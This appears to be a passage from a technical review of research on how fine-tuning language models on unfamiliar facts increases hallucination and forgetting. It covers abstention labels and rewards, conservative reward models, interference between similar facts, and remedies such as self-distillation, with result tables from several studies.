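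The hypothesis can't be literally true for open questions, because a model that doesn't know when someone was born will still reply with a year. Its fallback presumably depends on the type of question, even if it ignores the details.

### Same questions, different labels

Kang and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. They used MMLU, which has four-option exam questions, and TriviaQA, which has short-answer trivia questions. For each dataset, they trained several versions of the model, changing only the training answers to the unfamiliar questions. They tested each version on new questions ranging from most to least familiar.

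| Dataset | Answers to unfamiliar training items | Behavior as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | A, B, C and D equally often | approached 25% for each letter |
| MMLU | B and C equally often | approached 50% B and 50% C |
| TriviaQA | correct answers | more and more wrong answers |
| TriviaQA | "I don't know" | more and more "I don't know" |
| TriviaQA | a mixture, with "I don't know" on random items, familiar or not | "I don't know" about equally often at every level |

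Both MMLU models favored the correct letter on familiar questions, but on unfamiliar ones the model trained with B and C moved towards those letters even when the right answer was A or D.

The test with random labels is the most informative of the five. That model was trained on "I don't know" just as often as the model in the row above it, but did not learn when to give that answer. The benefit therefore came from pairing abstention with the model's own lack of knowledge, rather than from practice at abstaining. This also suggests that the model has some internal signal of unfamiliarity that training can link to a response.

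In these results, how failed items are labeled matters as much as whether they are in the training set. Training on the same unfamiliar trivia questions led models to invent more answers when the questions were paired with correct answers, and to abstain more when they were paired with "I don't know".

However, "unfamiliar" items include uncertain ones as well as failed ones. For TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues sampled 12 answers to each question before training and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. A question the model got right five times out of 12 therefore counted as unfamiliar. On MMLU, a question counted as unfamiliar if the model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. The behavior shifted gradually as test questions became less familiar, so the hypothesis fits failed items best and explains much less about what a model learns from an item it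 gets right a third of the time.

### What should abstaining pay?

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is whatever response earns the highest average reward across unfamiliar items. To test this, Kang and colleagues added a fifth option, E, to MMLU questions so the model could decline to answer. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining lost 3 points in one version and scored 0 in the other.

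A model that answers correctly with probability p expects to earn

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

A random guess among four options has p = 0.25 and so earns −1.75 on average, which is better than losing 3 points for abstaining but worse than losing none. As expected, when questions became less familiar, the model that lost 3 points for abstaining increasingly guessed, and the one that lost nothing increasingly abstained.

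The formula also covers partial knowledge. When abstaining loses 3 points, any chance of being right makes answering worthwhile. When abstaining scores 0, answering is better only if p is above 60%, so a model that has narrowed the options to two should still abstain, because an even guess has an expected score of −0.5. On TriviaQA, where a blind guess is almost never right, guessing has only a slight advantage over an abstention that loses 3 points, since a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of −2.95. The model with the 3-point abstention penalty still guessed more as questions became less familiar.

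Before reinforcement learning, Kang and colleagues used SFT to get the models to abstain on half of the MMLU questions and 40% of the TriviaQA questions, so that the training would have abstentions to reinforce. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning alone, without this preparation, did not reduce hallucination on open-ended questions, mainly because the model rarely tried "I don't know".

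The same study found that rewards could control abstention on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, but one of its two models changed abruptly. When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, Granite 3.3 2B never abstained and got 49.1% of the questions right. When the reward was 0.3, it declined every question, including those it could have answered. At the same setting, Qwen 3 4B declined 41% of questions, and its wrong answers fell to 10.3%, from a high of 32.5%. So the main result from Llama 2 7B holds for newer models, but a reward that suits one model can be too high for another.

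### Reward models guess too

A reward model also has to judge statements about things it doesn't know. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to score an answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Half the familiar training items were correct answers and half were wrong. The unfamiliar items were all correct in one version of the training data and all wrong in the other. On unfamiliar test questions, scores moved towards 1 with the first version and towards 0 with the second, whether or not the answer being scored was correct.

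This matters most for long answers. A biography mixes facts that the model knows with facts it doesn't, so developers can't replace the whole target with "I don't know". Someone would have to write a version that keeps the known facts and omits the rest. A reward can handle the mixture by counting facts. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for each true fact and subtracted 3 for each false one. They checked facts with FActScore, an automated system that splits an answer into claims and compares each with reference texts. FActScore was too slow and expensive to use on every answer during reinforcement learning, so they used a reward model instead.

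A reward model can err by scoring a false claim as true, which rewards the model for inventing things, or by scoring a true claim as false, which leads the model to leave out a detail it could have included. Kang and colleagues considered the first error more harmful and set out to build a *conservative* reward model, one that gives low scores to claims it can't judge.

Their method depends on whose answers the reward model learns from. The standard reward model learned from answers by GPT-3.5, a stronger OpenAI model. Some of these contained true facts that Llama 2 7B did not know, so the reward model learned that unfamiliar claims often deserve high scores. This is the same mismatch between demonstrator and model, now in the reward model's training data. The conservative reward model learned from Llama 2 7B's own answers. When Llama 2 7B writes about things it doesn't know, it is usually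 wrong, so unfamiliar claims mostly had low scores. Both reward models were trained on 10,000 examples per task, with labels from FActScore.

The table gives the average share of claims that were true in the finished models' short biographies and summaries of film and book plots.

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
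| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative reward stated at least as many true facts as the SFT model and far fewer false ones, so it did not become more accurate just by saying less. When asked about "Sam and Friends", an early TV puppet show, the SFT model described a small, yellow, furry dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is still slightly wrong but much closer.

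Caution about unfamiliar claims may not explain the whole gain. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores text written by a version of Llama 2 7B. The conservative reward model had learned from similar text, while the standard one had learned from text written by GPT-3.5. Learning the style and typical mistakes of Llama's answers could have made the conservative model more accurate in general. The short-answer experiments separate these explanations better because they changed only the mix of correct and wrong answers among unfamiliar items.

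### Evidence from other models

In the 2025 version of the paper, Kang and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA experiments on Mistral 7B, with both SFT and reinforcement learning, and saw the same pattern. Mistral 7B and the model used earlier are both small models from 2023. The researchers trained each model for one narrow task at a time, and they acknowledge that their account doesn't explain what happens with partly familiar questions. They also used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed, so their results don't fully answer the objection that a model might memorize new facts if developers fine-tuned all of its parameters.

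If the argument is right, teaching a model the missing facts before SFT should stop SFT from teaching it to guess. Liu and colleagues tested this with two add-on modules. They trained the first on the facts that the training answers would need. They then froze it and trained the second to give the answers, so the second module never had to produce a missing fact. At test time they removed the first module. The resulting model was more factual than models trained with existing methods, on both short questions and long answers. The method worked even when all the training facts were about fictitious people, which no model could have known beforehand. This is good evidence that unfamiliar facts do harm because the training answers contain facts the model cannot recall when it is trained on them.

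Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the argument on a newer model, Qwen 3 4B, and on ordinary requests to an assistant. They split each training answer into separate claims and checked which ones the base model could recall when asked in several ways. From these they built three training sets in which the base model knew all, half or none of the factual claims. Every set had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They then asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people.

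| Known claims in training answers | Biographies refused | Share of claims supported | Supported claims in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

The three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but one later refused to write 214 biographies and another only four. The random "I don't know" labels in Kang's experiment suggest why. If the ordinary answers are also full of facts the model lacks, missing knowledge no longer distinguishes the questions it should refuse from those it should answer. When half the claims were unknown, the damage was almost as great as when all were, so removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little.

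The improvement in accuracy is harder to interpret. The model that declined to answer about 214 people probably declined the most obscure ones, which raises its average on the rest, and it gave users fewer correct facts in total. Becker and colleagues ran this comparison on one model and one dataset. The answers with only known claims were also longer, averaging 16.5 claims against 12.6 for those with only unknown claims.

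These experiments mostly concern questions that the model could not reliably answer in the first place. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model made errors on facts it already knew, in a pattern that a habit of guessing does not easily explain.

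## What happens when a model is fine-tuned on facts it does not know?

Gekhman and colleagues measured how fine-tuning on unknown facts makes a model lose correct answers that it could give before. This loss is different from the harm of learning to guess, which should mostly affect questions that the model could not have answered anyway. They used the PaLM 2 model whose knowledge they had sorted with SliCK (the final version of their paper calls it PaLM 2-S). Each training set contained 6,142 questions from EntityQuestions, a public Wikidata-based collection, and the share of Unknown facts varied from none to all. The mix of question types stayed the same, so a set with more Unknown facts did not also contain more questions about, say, birthplaces.

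The researchers trained all of the model's parameters for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set, and tested it on 10,481 new questions of the same twelve types. No person, place or other entity appeared in both sets, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it learned in pre-training. They compared the model at two points. *Early stopping* is the epoch with the best accuracy on a separate development set, usually between the fifth and tenth. *Convergence* is the end of the 50 epochs, when the model reproduced every training answer.

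### Late damage

At early stopping, the model had learned most of the Known facts (the three SliCK categories other than Unknown) but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, even though SFT pushes hardest towards the answers that a model finds least likely. Practice on one Known fact probably helps with the others, since the model mainly has to learn to retrieve what it has stored, whereas it has to store each Unknown fact separately.

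Test accuracy was lower when more of the training facts were Unknown, and the gap widened as training continued. But the training sets were all the same size, so those with more Unknown facts also had fewer Known ones, and either difference could have lowered accuracy. To separate the two, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown facts from each set and trained on the rest. With early stopping, the deletion made almost no difference. At convergence, models trained on the full sets were less accurate than those trained on the filtered sets, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts. Models trained on the filtered sets lost very little accuracy between early stopping and convergence, so long training was not harmful by itself.

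Developers can therefore avoid most of the damage either by filtering out the Unknown facts or by stopping training early. Early stopping takes less compute, because it doesn't require sampling 170 answers per question to find those facts. But if a training run covers many tasks, each may have a different best stopping point. And because early stopping works by leaving most of the new facts unlearned, it doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn them.

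### The price of each new fact

Gekhman and colleagues recorded accuracy after every epoch and fitted a linear formula to the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known facts learned / all training facts) − 8.3 × (Unknown facts learned / all training facts)

Suppose half of the training facts are Known and half Unknown, and the model has learned half of each group. Each fraction is then 0.25, and the formula gives 36.9 + 1.8 − 2.1, or about 36.7%. A model that has learned all the Known facts and none of the Unknown ones would score 40.6%. If it then learns all the Unknown ones, its score drops to 36.4%, slightly below the 36.9% it would score if it had learned nothing.

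The real model trained on an even mix scored 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% at convergence. Both figures are about 2.4 points higher than the formula gives for the two extremes, but the 4.2-point fall is almost exactly what it predicts. The formula explains 86% of the variation in accuracy, although many of the data points are successive epochs of the same run and so are not independent. It also can't separate the effect of Unknown facts from that of long training, because the model learns these facts late. The filtered runs are better evidence for separating the two effects.

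### Why MaybeKnown facts work best

In a second experiment, each training set contained facts from a single SliCK category, except for one that had the natural mix of all four. The table gives accuracy in percent at early stopping and then at convergence.

| Training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown test questions | MaybeKnown test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
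| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

At early stopping, a model fine-tuned on MaybeKnown facts scores 3.1 points higher than one fine-tuned on HighlyKnown facts, the ones it knew best before fine-tuning. MaybeKnown questions make up about a quarter of the test set and account for roughly 2.5 of those points.

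A likely reason is that HighlyKnown facts leave the model little to learn beyond the format of the answers. With a MaybeKnown fact, the model has to choose between the right answer and a wrong one that it rates almost as likely, as with Punta Gorda and Belmopan for the capital of Toledo District. Practice with such choices seems to help with new questions where the model is unsure. Gekhman and colleagues demonstrated the benefit but did not test this explanation.

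At first, the natural mix showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy from the MaybeKnown set. About a quarter of the mix's facts were MaybeKnown, which was apparently enough, and the third that were Unknown had not yet had much effect. By convergence the model had learned the Unknown facts too, and accuracy had fallen to 41.8%. Accuracy with the MaybeKnown set fell only 0.4 points over the same period, so the set's main advantage over unfiltered data is that overtraining on it does little harm.

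WeaklyKnown facts are also uncertain items, but the model trained on them ended up getting more than a quarter of the HighlyKnown questions wrong. Before training, the model may have got such a fact right only once in 170 attempts. Uncertain items therefore seem to help only when the model already gets them right reasonably often. Training on items it rarely gets right harms the model in much the same way as training on items it fails, but to a lesser degree.

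### Harm to unrelated questions

Learning Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven question types left out of training. The researchers had excluded five other types that were too close to the training questions, such as where someone died, which overlaps with where someone was born. Learning Unknown answers to questions like "Where is this place located?" made the model worse at questions like "Who founded this organisation?". Accuracy fell by up to 6 points on the new types, compared with up to 14 on the trained ones. In the formula for the new types, the gain from Known facts is 3.2 and the loss from Unknown facts is 3.0, both less than half the figures for the trained types.

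### Is lower accuracy the same as hallucination?

Gekhman and colleagues use test accuracy to measure hallucination, yet a third of their test questions are about facts the model never knew. They argue that the model will get these wrong however it is trained, so differences in accuracy must come from facts it did know. The table supports this. Between early stopping and convergence, the model trained on Unknown facts lost 11.7 points overall. Weighted by their share of the test set, HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown questions contributed a loss of 13.6 points, and the other two categories contributed a gain of 1.9. Overall accuracy therefore slightly understates the damage to existing knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only HighlyKnown facts.

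Accuracy is a much weaker measure of invention in the wider sense, because the model answered every question and so made false statements about nearly all the Unknown facts both before and after training. The test can't show whether the model became more willing to invent answers. It also can't distinguish a fact that is gone from the model from one that is still stored but no longer produced.

When a model can decline to answer, its accuracy can fall without its hallucinations increasing. In another experiment, Gekhman and colleagues took the evenly mixed set and changed the answers to all its Unknown questions to "I don't know". At early stopping, a model fine-tuned on this set answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. At convergence, it answered 55.6%, again with 61.8% right. As a share of all test questions, right answers therefore fell from about 36% to 34%,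 and wrong answers from about 22% to 21%.

| Training answers to Unknown questions | Stage | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the true answer | early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| the true answer | convergence | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | convergence | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The new answers removed well over half of the false statements, but the model also gave fewer correct ones. Although the 61.8% figure stayed constant, the share of all questions answered correctly also fell by about 2 points during later training, less than half the loss with the original answers.

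### Do shorter runs do harm too?

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model for 50 epochs so that they could observe every stage of training. Few developers train for that long, but other experiments have found the damage much sooner, so it could also matter in practice.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained for only three epochs. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They used short biographies to teach a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the facts about 2,000 of them, and reserved half of those 2,000 for testing. They fine-tuned a baseline version on questions about the other 1,000. In each of four further versions, they replaced all the questions of one type with questions about people the model had not been trained on.

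| Question type replaced | Baseline accuracy on that type | Accuracy after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Subject of study | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy on the three unchanged types fell by about 3 points at most. Real facts from EntityQuestions showed the same pattern, with a large drop on the affected type and small drops on the others.

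These figures probably exaggerate what would happen with an ordinary training set. The baseline model knew these facts only weakly, answering about half of the test questions correctly even though it had been trained on the biographies. Replacing every question of a type also removed the model's practice at recalling known facts of that type. When Dang and colleagues kept some known facts of that type in the training set, accuracy fell only slowly until unknown facts dominated, but without them even a few unknown facts did severe damage. So a developer who checks only the overall share of unknown facts could miss a single topic where the model knows nothing.

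The number of epochs may also be a poor measure of how much training changes a model. In another test, Dang and colleagues passed question-and-answer text through the model only once, as extra pre-training. With 16 examples per update, accuracy on birth years was 56.0% when the birth years in the new text were unknown to the model and 65.5% when they were known. With one example per update, and therefore many more updates, the figures were 1.9% and 41.9%. A single pass can therefore do great harm if it changes the model enough. By comparison, Gekhman's setup used 128 examples per update, so 50 epochs came to about 2,400 updates.

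The order of training also matters. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts, then on a batch of known facts that made up a fifth of all the data. The model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts, and more accurate than one trained on the same data in shuffled order. Ordinary training data can also reduce accuracy. When Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on general instructions, its accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak.

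### Obscure facts from pre-training

Fine-tuning on a fact may do harm even if the fact appeared in pre-training. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) compares training on well-known facts with training on obscure ones. One experiment used an artificial language in which some subjects came up far more often than others in pre-training, though every fact used in fine-tuning had appeared at least once. Fine-tuning on the frequent subjects still gave accuracy about 10 points higher than fine-tuning on the rare ones, and the gap narrowed with longer pre-training.

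They then tested Llama 7B with questions about countries, sports and occupations. All the training answers were "USA", "soccer" or "actor", and the two training sets differed only in how popular their subjects were on Wikipedia. One set included a question about the actress Vanessa Angel, and the other included one about the little-known actor Edwin Wallock. The test questions all had other answers, so a model that had only learned to repeat the three training answers would fail. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. The gap was small for the most popular test subjects and larger for obscure ones, so the popular set did not lead to higher accuracy simply because it resembled the test.

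The original model scored 20.1% when prompted without fine-tuning, so even the obscure facts helped it learn to answer questions. The comparison therefore shows that obscure facts are less useful than popular ones, but not that they are harmful. A test on history exam questions is better evidence of harm. Llama scored 61.4% after training on the questions most familiar to it and 58.8% after training on the full set, so adding the less familiar questions made it worse. Ghosal and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate separately for each training set, so overtraining is unlikely to explain the drop. On short-answer questions, training on the more popular half of the data worked about as well as training on the whole set, or better, which is closer to the neutral result Gekhman and colleagues found at early stopping. Ghosal and colleagues sorted facts by popularity or by the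 model's loss rather than by pass rate, and their obscure half probably contained both uncertain and failed items.

They explain the damage through attention, the mechanism that decides how much each word in the prompt influences the next one. To answer a question about Edwin Wallock's occupation, a model can draw on the name or on the word "occupation". If the name is only weakly linked to the answer, the word "occupation" is the better clue to "actor", and training shifts attention towards it. In the one-layer model that they analysed mathematically, this shift affects every subject, including those the model knows well. The model gets a fact wrong once the attention on the name falls to

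attention on the name ≤ d / S

where S is the strength of the link between the name and the right answer, and d is a constant for that type of question. Weakly stored facts have a small S, so they should be the first to go.

Llama did pay less attention to names after training on obscure subjects. Dang and colleagues saw a similar shift in Qwen, and accuracy on the affected question type fell much less when they added a penalty for changes in attention. The PaLM 2 results fit the account only in part. At early stopping, training on Unknown facts instead of HighlyKnown ones lowered accuracy by 3 points on HighlyKnown questions and 7 on MaybeKnown questions, so the drop was larger for the facts the model knew less well. Between early stopping and convergence, however, accuracy fell by 40 points on HighlyKnown questions and only 16 on MaybeKnown ones.

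### New facts in a LoRA adapter

The models in these experiments were mostly base models, which have not been trained to decline questions. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, instead started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant. They trained a small LoRA add-on for ten epochs on between 1 and 3,000 Unknown facts. They then tested the model on 21,036 questions, on MMLU's exam questions and on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt people into false answers.

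| New facts | Test questions declined | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3,189 | 67.7% | 38.2% |
| 1 | 758 | 68.2% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 0 | 61.5% | 30.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 66.3% | 30.4% |
| 3,000 | not reported | 57.9% | 29.4% |

The model learned at least 98% of the new facts at every training set size, but got worse at other tasks. Training on ten facts lowered its MMLU score more than training on a hundred did, perhaps because the model began to repeat a few training answers. After training on ten facts, it answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times in the test.

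After training on 3,000 new facts, the model's knowledge improved on 22.2% of the test questions and worsened on 23.5%, judged by changes in their SliCK-style category. These figures overstate the benefit, because the test included the 3,000 training questions, which could account for up to 14 points of the improvement. Adding ten HighlyKnown facts for each new one cut the share that worsened to 14.9%. But the model then learned only 48% of the new facts, and its MMLU score dropped further, to 55.4%. Pletenev and colleagues did not test whether stopping training earlier would have given a better trade-off.

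The lost refusals are the clearest harm to honesty in this experiment, but Unknown facts may not be the main cause. After training on one Unknown fact, the model still declined 758 questions. When the researchers added ten HighlyKnown facts, it declined none. Apparently, training a model on plain answers it already knows can also teach it to stop saying that it doesn't know.

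## Are the resulting errors a habit of guessing or damaged memory?

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for why fine-tuning on unknown facts makes a model fail questions that it used to get right.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Which facts should suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Every training item rewards giving an answer, so the model learns to answer with or without grounds | About the same damage whatever the new facts look like |
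| Full memory | New facts compete with old ones for limited storage | All old facts, and more of them as new facts accumulate |
| Interference | Learning a new fact disturbs the stored form of similar facts | Old facts that resemble the new ones |

More than one explanation could be true, but the predictions differ enough to test.

### Invented towns

The 15-point drop mentioned earlier came from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then testing it on held-out HighlyKnown facts. With training on the known facts alone, accuracy remained stable, ending at 95.8%. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts.

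All three explanations fit this result. To tell them apart, Kaplan and colleagues taught the small model about made-up places, each paired with a real country. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country a place was in, and the model learned every new fact in every run.

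A million facts with city-like names lowered held-out accuracy by 39 points. With identifiers instead of these names, the loss was between 0 and 4 points at every size from a thousand to a million facts. Replacing the real countries with invented names or codes made almost no difference, so the damage depended on the name of the place rather than the answer.

The researchers then made up names that only partly resembled city names and taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind. Before fine-tuning, they measured similarity as the cosine between the model's internal representations of the invented places and those of real cities, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

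| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced with code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced with code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Full memory is a poor explanation here, because the model learned a million identifiers with little ill effect. But the model was probably nowhere near full. Picking one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million answers take under 8 million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion parameters. Storage limits could still matter for much larger amounts of new knowledge.

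The case against a habit of guessing is weaker than it looks, because a model can easily tell an identifier from a name and might have learned to guess only about identifiers. A habit that carries over to similar-looking questions would also produce a graded loss. Kaplan and colleagues found better evidence for interference by tracking how far the model's representations of held-out places moved during training. The representations moved by about 5% in the first epoch with both identifiers and city-like names, apparently because the model was learning the question format. They then stopped moving with identifiers, but continued to about 11% with city-like names. Learning about city-like names such as Bergadena therefore changed how the model represents real places, as well as how it responds to questions.

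### How Bergadena disturbs Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with an associative memory, a simple mathematical model of storage. Each subject has a key, which is the vector that represents it inside the network, and the memory uses the key to give every possible answer a score. Learning a new fact raises the score of its answer for the new key. It also raises that score for every other key, in proportion to how much the two keys overlap:

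change in Greece's score for Milan = push towards Greece × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

Suppose that, for Milan, Italy scores 3 and Greece scores 2. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece adds 2 to Greece's score for Bergadena. If the two keys overlap by 0.7, Greece gains 1.4 for Milan and reaches 3.4, so the model now puts Milan in Greece. If the new place is an identifier with an overlap of 0.1, Greece gains only 0.2 and Italy still wins. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore smaller changes to the other scores.)

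With thousands of new facts, the pushes go towards many different countries and partly cancel. What remains is a random disturbance, and the chance of forgetting an old fact rises with

η × √(S / d) / m

where η is the learning rate, S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old fact's key and all the new keys, d is the number of dimensions in a key, and m is the right answer's lead over its closest rival. More new facts and more overlap both increase S.

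The formula also predicts that facts with a small lead are lost first. In the small model, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43%, a larger drop than on HighlyKnown facts. The two larger models lost 18 to 19 points on MaybeKnown facts. When Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM 2 only on Unknown facts, accuracy fell most on HighlyKnown facts, which seemed to contradict the prediction. But when they trained it on the natural mix, it lost 5.9 points on MaybeKnown questions and 2.5 on HighlyKnown ones between early stopping and convergence. Training on known facts may protect the strongest ones.

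The formula is less good at predicting the amount of forgetting. If the similarities in the table were the true overlaps, a million identifiers would produce an S about 40 times as large as 10,000 city-like names. The identifiers should then cause more forgetting, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. Much of the measured similarity may be common to all names and codes, and forgetting may depend on the overlap that remains after subtracting it. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that their account predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much they cause.

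### Similar wording

Kaplan and colleagues kept the question fixed and varied the names, while Dang and colleagues studied how damage spreads from one question to another. Their dataset, Biography-Reasoning, adds twelve reasoning tasks to the direct questions about invented people described earlier. One task asks which field a person's subject belongs to, so the model must recall "Dentistry" before it can answer "Medicine".

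They trained a baseline model on reasoning tasks about known people, then trained other models with one task at a time switched to unknown people. They tested each of these models on the original task and on variants of it. If the original asked whether someone's birth year was odd, one variant asked in nearly the same words whether it was even, and another asked about odd years in very different words. The table shows average drops in accuracy relative to the baseline.

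| Test task | Words shared with the original | Relative drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

The damage depended much more on similarity in wording than on similarity in meaning. Some of this difference may come from lost training, however. The baseline had been trained on questions in the original wording about people it already knew about, which probably helped it most on similarly worded questions, and the replacement removed that training.

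Dang and colleagues trace the damage to attention. They measured how strongly the model attended to the person's name as it began to state a fact, focusing on the middle and later layers, where this attention is strongest. Attention to names generally fell most on the tasks where accuracy fell most. When the model attends less to the name, it attends more to the surrounding words, which could explain why accuracy falls together on questions that share those words.

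The test of the cause, a penalty on changes in attention, gave less clear results. The penalty protected the affected question type, but on other questions the model's attention to names fell further than it did without the penalty. Applying the same penalty to a model trained only on known facts lowered accuracy by 3.7% and attention to names by 9.2%. Training on known facts seems to increase a model's attention to names, and the penalty blocks that benefit along with the harm.

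### Lost or only hidden?

A model that places Milan in Greece may have lost the right answer, or it may still store the answer and fail to produce it. The effect of training order suggests much of the knowledge survives. In an early version of their paper, Dang and colleagues proposed a remedy based on this effect, called KnownPatch, which saves a small batch of known facts for the end of training. A final batch of 5% of the data recovered much of the lost accuracy and also helped with a question type the batch left out. The people in the test never appeared in the batch, so the model must still have stored the facts about them. KnownPatch is also practical, because picking out a few clearly known facts is much easier than finding every unknown one.

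Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that lost answers partly came back without any such batch. They pre-trained a small network on two groups of invented people, with each group's hometowns, employers and other details drawn from its own list. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose details all came from the second group's list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered even though fine-tuning included no facts about that group, and then slowly declined.

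The researchers explain the collapse and the slow decline separately. Questions about different people have a lot in common, so early training moves all the internal representations in the same direction, towards the new answers. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but answers from the second list now score higher than answers from the first. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, this shared shift begins to obscure the details that distinguish the new people, so training partly reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact build up and cause the slow decline. When the researchers subtracted the shared shift from the network's answer scores, the collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained.

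They found a similar pattern in OLMo 2 1B, a language model pre-trained on ordinary text. After training on invented people with random details, it lost many old facts, recovered some of them, and then slowly declined. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, it never recovered the old facts. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product is a clue to its manufacturer, as a car model is to its carmaker, so the shared shift stays useful and training does not undo it.

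They then removed only the strongest direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, so it is more useful as a diagnosis than as a remedy. It shows that, at least in this model, the drop in accuracy after fine-tuning can greatly overstate how much the model has lost.

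### Damage to unrelated questions

Learning the locations of places made PaLM 2 worse at answering questions about who founded an organization. Gekhman and colleagues took this effect on unrelated questions as a sign that the model had learned to give answers it had no basis for.

Overlap between names does not easily explain this spread, because places and organizations have different kinds of names, and Kaplan and colleagues ran their name experiments on only one type of question. The shared shift is a better candidate. In the OLMo 2 experiment, recall of the old facts collapsed even though they covered varied topics and no new answer began with the same token as an old one. Removing one direction per matrix restored most of that recall. If factual questions of all kinds share enough structure to shift together, interference would also reach unrelated questions, though it would plausibly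 damage them less than the trained types, as happened with PaLM 2.

A habit of answering also doesn't explain PaLM 2's errors well, because PaLM 2 already answered every question before fine-tuning. If a habit were the cause, fine-tuning could only have made the model guess when it still stored the answer, which is hard to distinguish from interference. Removing the strongest direction from PaLM 2's weight changes would help settle this. If accuracy on the unrelated questions returned, a hidden memory would be the more likely cause.

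### Protecting old facts

Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. *Self-distillation* adds a penalty that keeps a model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy, and then trained on the full mixture with

loss = next-token loss + λ × difference between the copy's probabilities and the model's

where λ, set to 1 here, controls the strength of the penalty. The second remedy was to train only the attention layers and freeze everything else, including the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and store much of a model's factual knowledge.

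| Training on half known, half unknown facts | New facts learned | Held-out facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

With self-distillation, held-out accuracy ended only about 2 points below its 93% peak, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Attention-only training protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, so it suits developers who want to teach a format or a style. It may not carry over to larger models. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training all the attention parameters was not enough, and the same protection came only from training a single type of attention matrix.

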